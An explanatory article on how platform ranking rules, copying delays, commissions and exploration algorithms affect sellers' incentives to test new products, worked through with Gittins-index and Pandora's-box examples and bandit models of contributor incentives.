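# How platform ranking and exploration policies shape a seller's incentive to test new products in an online marketplace

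## Platforms, sellers and products whose demand is unknown

An online marketplace is a website or app where many independent sellers offer goods to the same buyers. The company that runs it, called the platform, decides what buyers see when they search and often takes a cut of each sale. Amazon, Etsy and Taobao are examples. Sellers keep adding new products, and often nobody knows beforehand how well they will sell. Economists and computer scientists model this as a game in which the seller decides whether a new product is worth the cost of trying, and the platform sets the rules that determine much of what the seller earns if the product does well.

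An untested product is one that no seller has yet sold on the marketplace, so its demand there is unknown. To find out what it is, a seller must first spend money on designing or sourcing the product, photographing it, writing the listing and perhaps holding some stock. Seller testing means paying these costs to learn the demand.

A new seller's odds of making any sales can be poor. *Entry and Advertising on Digital Platforms* (Jin and Sun, 2025) followed new sellers on a large, unnamed Chinese marketplace. Of those who passed its identity check in 2019, about half received any visitors in the following year and 15% earned any revenue. Fewer than 1% reached the top tenth of all sellers by monthly revenue, which required only around 1,000 yuan of sales a month. These figures count sellers rather than products, and they presumably include people who registered and then did very little, so a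 serious test of a new product probably has better odds.

### What the platform controls

A new product earns nothing if buyers never see it. On the marketplace that Jin and Sun studied, almost all traffic to new sellers came from search. A product's exposure is the share of buyers to whom the platform shows it. Exposure depends largely on the ranking rule, which uses the platform's information about products to decide the order in which buyers see them.

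Platforms base that rule on different factors. Li, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets*, report that Amazon names price, delivery speed and satisfaction after purchase among its search signals, and that Etsy began in October 2024 to favour eligible US listings with shipping charges below six dollars. They model any such rule as a score for each product. The chance that a buyer looks at a product next is proportional to its score, so only relative scores matter, and any exposure that one product gains comes from the others.

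Many ranking systems rely on past clicks and sales, which an untested product doesn't have. *Representation Curriculum* (2026), a paper on training such systems for online shopping, describes how this can create a feedback loop. Products with a long history of exposure rank high and get even more exposure, which keeps new suppliers from being seen.

A platform can instead favour new listings in search. Etsy (2018) told its sellers that a new listing gets a small, temporary boost so that the company can see how shoppers respond and give the listing a quality score. According to Etsy's help pages in 2024, clicks, favourites and purchases feed into this score, and a new listing starts from a neutral value. Sellers can also buy exposure, for instance through Amazon's Sponsored Products, where they bid for placement and pay per click.

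The commission, α, is the fraction of a sale's revenue that the platform keeps. Amazon's version, called a referral fee, is a percentage of the total sales price, including delivery and gift wrapping, and the rate varies by category. With this kind of fee, the platform receives part of the revenue from a successful test but bears none of the test's cost. Not every marketplace depends on commissions. The one in Jin and Sun's data made about 80% of its revenue from advertising and charged commissions only to large sellers.

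The platform can also compete with its sellers. *Understanding Strategic Platform Entry and Seller Exploration* (Seo, Wang and Parkes, 2026) gives the examples of Amazon, which sells products under its AmazonBasics label, and Apple, which offers its own apps in its App Store. Copying, which economists also call platform entry, means that the platform launches its own version of a product that a seller has shown to be in demand. The copying delay, T, is the number of periods the platform waits before doing so. The platform holds every seller's sales records, which help it choose which products to copy. The European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts the use of such non-public business data to gain a competitive advantage.

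### Two meanings of exploration

Researchers use the word "exploration" for two different activities. Seo and colleagues' paper studies seller testing, in which the seller pays to develop a product and finds out whether anyone wants it. *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (Baek, Dinev and Lykouris, 2026) studies platform exploration, in which the platform uses some of its buyers' attention by deliberately placing a new product among the few that a buyer sees.

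Baek and colleagues give the example of a search for "sweater". Thousands of listings match, nearly all attention goes to the first page, and a new sweater on that page pushes out one that would have sold reliably. But if the new sweater isn't shown there, nobody buys or reviews it, so neither the platform nor later buyers find out how good it is. *The importance of exploration in online marketplaces* points out that exploration also exposes the platform's existing buyers, its most valuable users, to unknown sellers, and some of them will have a bad experience.

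A seller's testing and a platform's exploration can each fail without the other. A seller who pays for a test but gets no visitors learns almost nothing about demand. A platform that reserves good slots for new products has nothing to put in them if sellers stop developing any. Models tend to treat one side as fixed. In Baek and colleagues' model, new products arrive without any seller deciding whether to make them. In Seo and colleagues' model, a test always reveals demand, as if exposure were never scarce.

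*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) connects platform exploration to the incentive to invest in quality, though for creators of online content rather than sellers of goods. Creators choose how much to invest in quality before release, knowing that the platform will show their work to some number of viewers and promote it further if enough of them like it. Guaranteed early views raise the return on that investment, so they affect how much good work is made as well as helping the platform identify it.

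### Who pays for a test and who learns from it

A test is an investment in which the seller pays a definite cost now for a chance of income later. Unlike money spent on a delivery van, much of the money spent on a test buys knowledge, which the seller cannot keep private.

If a seller tries out a folding bicycle trailer and it sells, later buyers can read the reviews and judge whether it suits them. Rival sellers see its sales rank, conclude that demand exists, and list something similar without having taken the risk that nobody would want one. The platform learns about this demand in more detail from its own records. If the trailer instead falls in the rankings, rivals who see this save the cost of trying one themselves.

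Economists call this kind of benefit to outsiders a positive externality, or spillover, and they usually expect people to do too little of whatever produces it. The seller compares the cost of the test with the income it expects for itself and leaves out what everyone else would gain, so some tests that would be worthwhile for the marketplace as a whole never happen. Buyers have a similar problem. The first person to try an unknown product takes the risk and later buyers get the information, which Jin and Sun describe as free-riding.

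Marketplaces may not always test new products too little. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Platforms and the Exploration of New Products*, accept the spillover between buyers but find that the direction of any bias is not obvious when sellers set their own prices and the platform takes a commission. In their theory, a platform sometimes has no reason to steer buyers toward either new or established products, and sometimes wants to steer them toward established ones.

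A seller with some market power can offer the trailer cheaply at first and raise the price once good reviews are in, capturing part of the value that early buyers' reviews create for later buyers. If rivals or the platform are selling the same trailer by the time the reviews arrive, the seller can capture little of that value.

### Earning now or learning first

Even a seller with no rivals and nothing to fear from the platform faces a hard choice between sticking with a product that already sells fairly well and trying a new one that might do better or might be a waste. In *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki call the first exploitation, which means playing the option one believes to be best, and the second exploration, which means trying the options to find the best.

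The standard model of this choice is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and can play one per round. With each play, the gambler earns something and learns about that machine. For a seller, each product is a machine. If the machines are independent and each changes only when played, the best strategy is to play the machine with the highest Gittins index, a score that the gambler can calculate for each machine separately.

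Always choosing the option with the best record so far is a poor rule. In *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, Bimpikis and Papanastasiou give the example of two service providers, one with eight good reviews and two bad, the other with one of each. A customer who cares only about the next purchase picks the first provider, and so does every later customer as long as that provider's good reviews outnumber its bad ones. The second provider may well be better, but nobody will find out if no one chooses it. The platform would like to know, but it can learn only from choices that customers make for their own reasons.

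A patient player will pay for tests that an impatient one turns down, because the cost of a test comes at the start and most of the reward comes later. The discount factor measures this patience. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on income one period later. With a factor of 0.9, an income of 100 next period counts as 90 today, and 100 in two periods counts as 81. An income of 1 in every period, starting now and continuing forever, is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With a factor of 0.95, the same stream is worth 20.

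### Why it matters who commits first

A seller deciding whether to test a product has to forecast what the platform will do with the result. Seo and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and the other players observe it and respond. The platform leads by setting its copying delay and, in some versions, its commission. In Li and colleagues' model of ranking, the platform also moves first, by setting the ranking rule. Sellers then choose their advertising, followed by their prices, and buyers search last.

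*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show that a player can gain a lot by leading. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can instead commit to Down before the follower moves, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 2. Announcing Down without committing to it would not help, because the leader would still gain by switching to Up, and the follower would expect the switch and play Left.

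Commitment is a promise about future conduct that binds the platform even when breaking it would benefit the platform. A promise to leave successful products alone for T periods has the same structure as Down. The platform has reason to make this promise because sellers who believe it will test more, but it also has reason to break the promise as soon as one of those tests succeeds.

As evidence that real platforms can commit to their policies, Seo and colleagues point to published fees and policies and to exclusivity clauses. Bimpikis and Papanastasiou argue that the information platforms display comes from algorithms set in advance, and that adjusting it case by case would cost too much on a site with so many products. Neither argument applies to every policy over every length of time. Amazon publishes its seller fees but announces updates near the end of each year, so a seller whose test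 takes three years to recover its cost cannot learn the third year's commission from the published fees.

### A safe product and a risky one

Seo and colleagues work through their model with two types of product, which make the seller's problem concrete enough to calculate with.

| | Product A (safe) | Product B (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test, paid once | 50 | 120 |
| Income per period if demand is high | 100 | 200 |
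| Income per period if demand is low | 50 | 0 |
| Chance that demand is high | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The seller knows all of these numbers before starting, for example from market research or experience with similar goods, but does not know which of the two outcomes it will get. To find out, it pays the cost of one test, sells the product in that same period and sees the demand, which then stays at that level. Product A earns something even when it disappoints, so a seller may be content to keep selling it, whereas a failed B earns nothing.

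The seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the platform's is 0.95, so the platform is more patient. The seller can offer only one product at a time. This makes the problem a bandit, because the seller earns nothing from A in any period when it offers B, although it can return to a product it has already tested.

The platform copies only products with high demand. It copies them T periods after the test reveals that demand, and from then on takes all of their income. If the platform also charges a commission at rate α, the seller keeps a fraction 1 − α of its income but still pays the full 50 or 120.

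The numbers are illustrative and have no currency. Seo and colleagues chose them to represent two kinds of product rather than estimating them from sales. The model makes two strong assumptions, that a seller learns demand all at once and that it loses every customer if the platform copies its product. Real sellers rarely learn demand all at once, because a slow first month can mean either that buyers don't want the product or that few have seen it. They would also usually keep some customers after being copied.

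## How a seller chooses which product to test first

Suppose the platform never copies a product, charges no commission and shows every buyer everything the seller lists. The choice between products A and B then depends only on their costs and odds, and A looks like the better one to test first. A earns an average of 75 per period, which is worth 750 at a discount factor of 0.9, or 700 after paying for the test. B earns an average of 40 per period, which is worth 400, or 280 after the test.

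Yet the seller does better by testing B first, because it can switch to A if B fails. In that case, the seller loses 120 and tests A one period later. If B succeeds, it earns 200 in every period, twice the most that A can earn.

### Valuing both orders

If the seller tests B first, it pays 120 for the test. With probability 0.2, it earns 200 per period from this period on, which is worth 2,000 today. With probability 0.8, it earns nothing this period and turns to A in the next. A is worth 700 at that point, or 630 today after discounting. The expected value of testing B first is therefore −120 + 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 630 = 784.

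If the seller tests A first, then with probability 0.5 A earns 100 per period, which is worth 1,000. Testing B next would also be worth exactly 1,000 on average, so the seller may as well keep A. With probability 0.5, A earns only 50 per period. Keeping it would be worth 500, but testing B with A as a fallback is worth −120 + 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 500 = 640, so the seller tests B. Overall, testing A first is worth −50 + 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (50 + 0.9 × 640) = 763.

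The right order gains the seller only 21, less than 3%, but the order has a much bigger effect on whether anyone finds out about B. B is always tested if the seller starts with it, but only half the time if the seller starts with A, because the seller then moves on to B only when A disappoints.

A seller who can run only one test should still choose A, since 700 is greater than 280. Testing B first makes sense only because A will still be available afterwards.

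### A score for each product

With two products the seller can compare the orders by hand. With ten there are more than three and a half million orders, and the best choice changes as results come in. The seller can avoid all of this by always offering the product with the highest Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins devised in the 1970s. A product's index is the largest value that the seller can achieve for this ratio:

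E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] ÷ E[1 + γ + γ² + …]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the net income from the product in each period the seller offers it, and r₀ includes the cost of the test. The discount factor is γ, and E means the average over possible outcomes. Both sums end when the seller stops offering the product, and the seller picks the stopping rule that maximizes the ratio.

The index is expected income in today's money divided by the expected time spent on the product, with later periods counting for less. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff*, therefore interpret it as a discounted average reward per period.

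Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, suggest another way to think about it, by comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. Suppose the seller can switch at any time to a guaranteed income of g per period and keep it forever. The seller will want to try B first if g is small, but not if g is large. The index of B is the value of g at which the seller is indifferent between trying B and taking the guarantee.

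That value is 100. Taking a guaranteed 100 per period from the start is worth 1,000. Testing B first, and taking the guarantee only if B fails, is also worth 1,000 (−120 + 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000). This is why a seller whose A already earns 100 per period had nothing to gain or lose by testing B.

### Keeping a dud or dropping it

When a product's demand can turn out only high or low, the seller has three options worth considering. It can choose not to test the product, which scores 0. It can test the product and keep selling it whatever the result, or test it and drop it after one period if demand is low. The seller has no reason to drop the product if demand is high, because that is the best possible outcome.

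Seo and colleagues derive the ratio for both plans, with a copying delay and a commission included. Without those, and writing c for the cost of the test, p for the chance of high demand, and H and L for high and low income per period, the formulas are:

Keep a dud: [−c + pH/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)L/(1 − γ)] ÷ [1/(1 − γ)]

Drop a dud: [−c + pH/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)L] ÷ [p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)]

The index is the larger of the two, or 0 if both are negative. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 1/(1 − γ) is 10, and the results for the two products are as follows.

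| | Expected net income | Expected discounted time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, keep a dud | 700 | 10 | 70 |
| A, drop a dud | 475 | 5.5 | 86.4 |
| B, keep a dud | 280 | 10 | 28 |
| B, drop a dud | 280 | 2.8 | 100 |

A failed B earns nothing, so dropping it loses no income and cuts the expected time from 10 to 2.8. This raises the ratio of income to time from 28 to 100. The same plan helps A less because a disappointing A still earns 50 per period.

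Once the seller has tested a product, that product's index is its income per period. A disappointing A therefore scores 50, and the seller keeps it unless another product scores higher. In the example, the seller tests B (100) first and keeps it if it succeeds (200). If B fails (0), the seller tests A (86.4) and keeps it whatever the result, so an index of 86.4 doesn't mean that the seller will drop a disappointing A. Seo and colleagues report the same behaviour for a seller who faces no copying.

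B's lead depends on the seller being fairly patient. With a discount factor below 0.875, the same formulas put A first.

### Why the highest score comes first

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives an intuitive proof that following the index is optimal. The proof can be sketched by imagining that the seller pays a fee each period to offer a product.

The fee for an untested product starts at its index, the highest fee at which the test is still worthwhile, which is 100 for B and 86.4 for A. If a test goes badly and the seller would rather stop offering the product than keep paying, the fee falls until the product is just worth offering again. It falls to 0 for a failed B and to 50 for a disappointing A. After a good result, the fee stays the same.

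With these fees, no strategy makes a profit on average, but a seller breaks even if it never abandons a product that earns more than its fee. Its income after testing costs then equals the fees it pays, so the best strategy is the one under which the seller pays the most in fees. Early payments count for more than late ones, so the seller should pay the highest fees first. This is always possible because the fee on a product never rises. The seller does this by offering the product with the highest index at each step.

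In the example, total fees are higher when the seller starts with B, as expected. The seller pays 100 in the first period and keeps paying 100 per period if B succeeds. If B fails, the seller pays 86.4 to test A, then either 86.4 or 50 per period. The average discounted total is 784. Starting with A puts the 86.4 fee before the 100 fee, and the average discounted total is 763.

The proof needs three conditions. The products must be independent, so that testing one neither reveals anything about another nor changes its sales. A product must not change while the seller isn't offering it. And the seller must discount income by the same factor in every period.

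Real products often break these conditions. A seller who tests a folding bicycle trailer in red also learns much about the blue one. Christmas decorations lose most of their value if the seller spends December testing something else. If competitors may copy a product, the time before they do also passes while the seller tests other products. Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem rather fragile for reasons like these, but they also describe problems where the index works well without being optimal. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (Wang, 2023) proves the theorem without full independence, under a weaker condition on how information about the options is related.

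### Pandora's boxes

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studies a closely related problem in which a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each box contains a prize of unknown size and costs something to open. Pandora can open as many as she likes, one after another, but keeps only the best prize.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the certain prize that would make Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. If opening a box takes no time, its reservation price z solves c = E[max(x − z, 0)], where c is the cost of opening it and x is the prize. The average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting shortfalls as zero, then equals the cost. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once she has a prize bigger than the reservation price of every box still closed.

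Weitzman illustrates this with a company that is looking for a cheaper way to make something and can develop two technologies.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Saving if it goes well | 100 | 240 |
| Saving if it goes badly | 55 | 0 |
| Chance that it goes well | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. The company should still start with omega, because that gives 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The order makes little difference here, as with products A and B, but it matters a great deal in other problems. Scully and Terenin note that a searcher who always opens the box with the best immediate expected gain can do arbitrarily worse than one who follows Weitzman's rule.

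Weitzman's explanation is that the only reason to open a box now rather than later is the chance of ending the search with a high prize. A box's place in the order doesn't depend on how bad its bad outcomes are, as long as they stay below its reservation price. Spreading out its good outcomes moves it forward. Boxes with unlikely but very large prizes are therefore good candidates to open early, even if Pandora will probably end up with something else.

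The reservation price is a special case of the Gittins index. *Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) obtains Pandora's problem from the general one by assuming that a single step resolves all uncertainty about an option. Seo and colleagues make the same assumption about a seller's test. Their seller differs from Pandora only in earning income while it searches. Weitzman warned that such income could overturn his rule in extreme cases, because it might be best to start with a cheap, safe project that brings in money during the search. The Gittins index avoids this problem by counting the income from every period, including the test period.

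### Cutting revenue but not costs

Suppose the platform's policies multiply all of the seller's revenue by a factor v between 0 and 1, while the testing costs stay at 50 and 120. A commission at rate α has this effect, with v = 1 − α. So does a loss of exposure, if the platform shows the seller's products to only a fraction v of the buyers who would otherwise have seen them and sales fall in proportion. The thresholds below are calculated from Seo and colleagues' two illustrative products, so they are not estimates of the level at which a real commission starts to do harm.

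Starting with B is now worth 940v − 156 to the seller, and starting with A is worth 867v − 104. Starting with B brings in 73 more in revenue before the cut but costs 52 more in testing. With no cut, the extra revenue more than covers the extra testing cost. Once v falls below 52/73, or about 0.71, it no longer does, and the seller switches to testing A first. The indices of the two products cross at the same value of v.

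| v | Equivalent commission | Index of A | Index of B | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 86.4 | 100 | Tests B, then A if B fails |
| 0.85 | 15% | 72.0 | 78.6 | Tests B, then A if B fails |
| 0.60 | 40% | 48.2 | 42.9 | Tests A, then B if A disappoints |
| 0.40 | 60% | 29.1 | 14.3 | Tests only A |
| 0.25 | 75% | 14.8 | 0 | Tests only A |

The seller never tests B when v is below about 0.46, because even a disappointing A is then better than paying to try B. A seller without A would test B until v fell to 0.30, below which the expected revenue of 400v doesn't cover the cost of 120. A is worth testing until v falls to about 0.07.

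When v falls from just above 0.71 to just below it, the probability that the seller tests B drops from 1 to 0.5, and the average number of products it tests falls from 1.8 to 1.5. The seller's income changes smoothly over the same range, so a platform that raised its commission from 28% to 30% would change what sellers test far more than what they earn.

So a commission that treats all products alike falls hardest on those with costly, risky tests. Weitzman's formula for a simple box shows why. If a box costs c to open, takes no time to open, and contains a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is R − c/p. The term c/p is the average amount spent on opening such boxes for each prize found. For a product like B it is 120/0.2 = 600, since the seller pays for an average of five tests per success. A commission reduces R but does not change c/p.

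This effect depends on the cost of the test relative to the revenue the seller expects from it, not on risk alone. That ratio is 30% for B and under 7% for A. If B were just as unlikely to succeed but cost only 12 to test, it would stay ahead of A at every commission that left either product worth testing.

The harm also depends on the platform taking a share of the revenue without paying a share of the cost. If it took 40% of revenue and paid 40% of the cost of every test, both indices would shrink by 40% and the seller would test the same products in the same order as before.

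### Slower learning, unknown odds and larger sellers

In the example, one period of sales shows whether there is demand for the product. Scully and Terenin show that the index rule remains optimal when information about an option arrives in stages, or one observation at a time, as when each visitor to a listing either buys or leaves. The index then depends on the record so far and is much harder to calculate. Slower learning can help a risky product, because a seller who can run a cheap first test and drop an unpromising idea before paying for the rest doesn't spend the full 120 on every failure. But losing exposure does more damage than the calculation with v allows for, because a seller with fewer visitors also takes longer to find out whether anyone wants the product.

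The assumption that the seller knows the odds is harder to defend. B comes first if its chance of success is 0.2, but A comes first if that chance is below about 0.17, and few sellers could tell the difference before a launch. Chen and Urgun show that an index rule can still work under this uncertainty if the seller judges each option by the least favourable odds it considers plausible. If the seller knew only that B's chance lay between 0.15 and 0.25, it would use 0.15, which gives B an index of about 77, and would test A first. For a cautious seller, uncertainty about the odds therefore makes B less attractive to test first, much as a commission does.

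Most of the argument about order depends on the limit of one product at a time, which is reasonable for one person with a small workshop and savings for one launch. A company with plenty of staff and money could test A and B together and keep both, since each is worth more than it costs. The threshold of 0.71 would then not matter, and a commission would change the company's choices only if it made a product unprofitable on its own, which happens at 0.30 for B and 0.07 for A. Many sellers can run several tests but not every test they can think of. Weitzman left parallel search out of his model and thought it very hard to include, though he expected something like his rule to remain part of any good strategy.

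## How ranking rules reward or punish a test

The calculations so far assume that the seller loses the same fraction of revenue whether a product succeeds or fails. But many ranking rules use a product's early results to decide how much exposure it gets later. Such a rule can make a success worth far more than a mediocre result, and it also gives the seller a reason to tamper with the results.

### Keeping a product only if it sells

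One simple ranking rule is a sales target. The platform shows a new product to some buyers and keeps showing it only if enough of them buy. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia (2025) analyse such targets in *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing*, using a model with one platform, one seller and two periods. Their paper is about the prices a seller charges on different sales channels, not whether to test a product, but demand for the product in the model is initially unknown.

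The product appeals to a fraction θ of the buyers who see it. Those buyers will pay up to 1 for it, and the rest will pay nothing. In their slides on the paper, Bar-Isaac and Shelegia specify that when the platform doesn't know θ, the seller doesn't know it either. The seller also has its own website, where it pays no commission, but buyers only learn of the product by seeing it on the platform. Some of them dislike ordering from the website and others prefer it. Events run as follows:

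1. The platform commits to a ranking rule.
2. The seller sets one price on the platform and another on its website.
3. The platform shows the product to a first group of buyers, who decide whether to buy and where.
4. The platform sees its own sales but not the website's. Following its rule, it either shows the product to a second group or gives the place to something else.

The rule can be one of three types. A restricted algorithm uses only prices and sales on the platform. An off-platform-price algorithm also uses the price on the website. A price-parity algorithm uses information from the platform but does not show any product that is cheaper on the website.

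Under a restricted algorithm, the seller can raise its recorded sales without making the product more popular. It can charge more on its website, so that buyers who would have ordered there use the platform instead. In Bar-Isaac and Shelegia's numerical example, the commission is 40%, the second group is twice as large as the first, and θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A seller with no target to meet would charge 1 on the platform and 0.90 on the website, and a quarter of interested buyers would use the website. If a seller with a target charges 1.20 on the website, nobody buys there and every sale counts towards the target.

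In equilibrium, though, the platform expects the higher website price because it knows what the seller stands to gain, so it isn't fooled. Suppose θ is 0.5. If the seller sends all its buyers to the platform, it sells to 50% of viewers there, and the platform correctly infers that θ is 0.5. If it kept its website price at 0.90, it would sell to only 37.5% of them, and the platform would infer that θ was 0.375. So the seller has to inflate its sales to avoid looking worse than it is, which in the example costs it 11% of its first-period profit. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia compare the seller to an employee in models of career concerns, who works extra hard early on to impress an employer who already expects the extra effort.

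The evidence that sellers send customers to Amazon to improve their search ranking comes from marketing advice, not sales data. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia cite BigCommerce, which advises sellers to link to their products on Amazon even if they have their own website, because a place among the top search results is worth more than a single sale.

### Why good products go unpromoted

The platform could set its target to keep a new product whenever it is better than its replacement. If the replacement appeals to 20% of buyers, keeping every product with θ above 0.2 would give the second group the best available choice. Even this target makes the seller raise its website price to about 0.97, and about 81% of first-period sales then take place on the platform.

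Under Bar-Isaac and Shelegia's formulas, the platform earns more by keeping only products that appeal to more than 47% of buyers (θ above 0.47). The seller is then worried enough about the second period to give up all its website sales, so the platform collects commission on every first-period sale. But the platform also drops products that appeal to between 20% and 47% of buyers, even though each is better than its replacement. These make up 27% of new products in the example.

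The distortion depends on how good the replacement is. If the replacement appeals to more than 47% of buyers, the merit-based target is already high enough to make the seller give up its website sales, so the platform has no reason to raise it. If the replacement is worthless, the platform keeps every new product.

The platform must also commit to the higher target. After the first period, it would rather keep a product that appeals to 40% of buyers than replace it with one that appeals to 20%. If sellers expected the platform to keep the product, the threat of replacement would not affect their prices.

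A platform that can see website prices doesn't need a distorted target. With an off-platform-price algorithm, the platform shows the product only if the website price is high enough to drive everyone to the platform, and then promotes it on merit. Buyers lose out because they all pay the most they are willing to. A price-parity algorithm also leads to promotion on merit if the restriction binds in both periods, and it lets buyers choose the channel they prefer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a parity clause used by Booking.com was illegal. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia's result suggests that if platforms are banned from using outside prices, they may turn to sales targets that leave more good products unseen.

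### What a target does to the decision to test

The seller in Bar-Isaac and Shelegia's model has no costs, so it never has to decide whether the product is worth trying. Adding a cost to their example suggests how a target would affect that decision, though this is an inference from the model and not one of their findings.

Suppose the product sells for $10 on the platform, the first group has 1,000 buyers and the second has 2,000. If the platform promotes on merit, the seller can expect to earn about $9,840 over the two periods. If it uses the target that is more profitable for the platform, the seller can expect $8,250. A $9,000 test is therefore worth running only under the merit-based target. A platform that understood this would lower its target to avoid losing the product, but in the model the product is always offered, so the platform has no reason to do so.

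A target also affects which products sellers prefer to test. In the earlier example, the safe product A earns 100 or 50 per period, and the risky product B earns 200 or nothing. Suppose the platform shows any new product for one period, then drops it permanently if its revenue falls short of the target. If the seller's discount factor is 0.9, the two tests are worth the following amounts.

| Revenue target in the first period | Value of testing only A | Value of testing only B |
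|---|---|---|
| No target | 700 | 280 |
| 75 | 475 | 280 |
| 150 | 25 | 280 |

A seller who can run only one test switches from A to B when the target rises to 150. The higher target removes the income that follows a moderate result, which makes up much of A's value but none of B's, because B has no moderate result. A commission has the opposite effect because it reduces B's value the most.

This comparison assumes that a successful B always reaches the target, but a good product can miss it in a bad month. Suppose a successful B sells to 8% of visitors on average, and the platform shows it to 100 visitors before deciding its future. If q is the chance that a successful B reaches the target, the test is worth −120 + 0.2 × (200 + 1,800q), where 1,800 is the present value of the later income.

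| Sales needed from 100 visitors | Chance that a successful B reaches the target | Value of testing B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 247 |
| 8 | 55% | 119 |
| 10 | 28% | 20 |

A target of eight sales more than halves the value of testing a product that sells to 8% of visitors, even though it sounds fair. It also gives the seller a strong reason to interfere with the test. The seller would pay up to 128 to raise its chance of passing from 55% to 91%, which is more than the test itself costs. If all sellers paid to improve their chances and the platform raised its target to allow for it, the extra spending would become part of the cost of every test.

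### How a learning algorithm shares out exposure

A sales target makes a single decision on a single date. A learning algorithm instead adjusts each product's exposure as results come in. One well-known family of these algorithms uses an upper confidence bound, which ranks a product by how good it could plausibly be given the data so far. Ghosh (2013), in *Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, gives the score as

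share of viewers who responded well + √(2 ln N ÷ n)

where N is the total number of viewers the platform expects, n is the number who have seen this product, and ln is the natural logarithm. A good response could be an upvote or a purchase. The platform shows every product once. After that, it shows each new viewer the product with the highest score, records the response and recalculates.

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for a product that few people have seen and halves each time the number of viewers quadruples. A new product gets exposure at first because the platform has little data on it, and keeps that exposure only if viewers respond well.

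Suppose N is 10,000 and an established product has had 1,000 viewers, 30% of whom responded well. Its bonus is 0.136, so its score is 0.436. A new product with 50 viewers, 20% of whom responded well, has a bonus of 0.607 and a score of 0.807, so it ranks first despite its worse record. How long it stays there depends on how well viewers respond.

| Share of the new product's viewers who respond well | Viewers before its score falls below the established product's |
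|---|---|
| 0% | about 97 |
| 10% | about 163 |
| 20% | about 331 |
| 25% | about 534 |

Purchases are much rarer than upvotes, so bad products take longer to detect. If the established product sells to 3% of viewers and the new one to 1%, the new one gets about 760 viewers before it ranks below the established one.

Like the Gittins index, this score depends only on a product's own record. But the platform calculates it to learn what buyers like, and the formula leaves out the seller's development costs. Whether the rule encourages testing depends on how sellers respond to the exposure it gives them.

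### When contributors know the rule

*Learning and incentives in user-generated content* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2013) analyzes bandit algorithms when people decide whether to supply an option and how good to make it, whereas standard analyses take the options as given. The paper is about reviews, forum answers and videos, but a seller deciding whether to develop a product faces a similar choice.

As Ghosh describes the model, each potential contributor chooses whether to take part and what quality to produce. Higher quality is harder to produce but makes viewers more likely to vote for the contribution. Contributors want as many views as possible. The platform shows each viewer one contribution and uses the votes to learn which are best. Ghosh and Hummel measure the platform's performance by regret, the gap between the best quality anyone could have produced and the quality viewers see, added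 up over all viewers. A good rule makes the average gap per viewer shrink towards zero as the number of viewers grows.

The upper-confidence-bound rule passes this test if the number of viewers, N, grows faster than the number of potential contributors multiplied by ln N. All potential contributors then take part, and the chance that any of them chooses a quality clearly below the best goes to zero. The platform has plenty of viewers left after it finds the best contributions, so being among the best brings a large reward.

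The result reverses if the number of viewers per contributor stays limited. No contributor then chooses a quality above a fixed cap, however large the site becomes. In the extreme case of 10,000 contributions and 10,000 viewers, showing each contribution once uses up the whole audience, so an excellent contribution gets the same single view as a terrible one.

Ghosh and Hummel's remedy is to pick a random subset of contributions, no larger than the square root of the number of viewers, and run the same rule on only those. With 10,000 contributions and 10,000 viewers, the platform would pick 100. Each contributor has only a 1% chance of being picked, but one who is picked and is clearly better than the others could win most of the 10,000 views. The expected reward for standing out is then close to 100 views instead of one. The remedy works for any number of contributors up to the number of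 viewers, including when contributors have different costs or each viewer sees several contributions.

Ghosh notes that an older algorithm, which also explores a random subset, has low regret when the options' quality is fixed but not when contributors choose that quality. A rule that is good at finding good products may therefore not lead sellers to make them.

### The flood of weak entries

In Ghosh and Hummel's model, all contributors decide at the start. In Liu and Ho's *Incentivizing High Quality User Contributions* (2018), they arrive one at a time, each with an item whose quality is already fixed. Each contributor knows that quality and decides only whether posting the item is worth the cost.

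Any standard bandit algorithm then attracts too many entries. To keep regret low, the algorithm must show each new item a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the total number of viewers. On a large enough site, those views are worth more than the cost of posting, even for a poor item. Nearly everyone who arrives early enough to collect the views therefore posts. Testing all these entries takes up a share of the audience that doesn't shrink as the site grows, a problem Liu and Ho call the curse of exploration.

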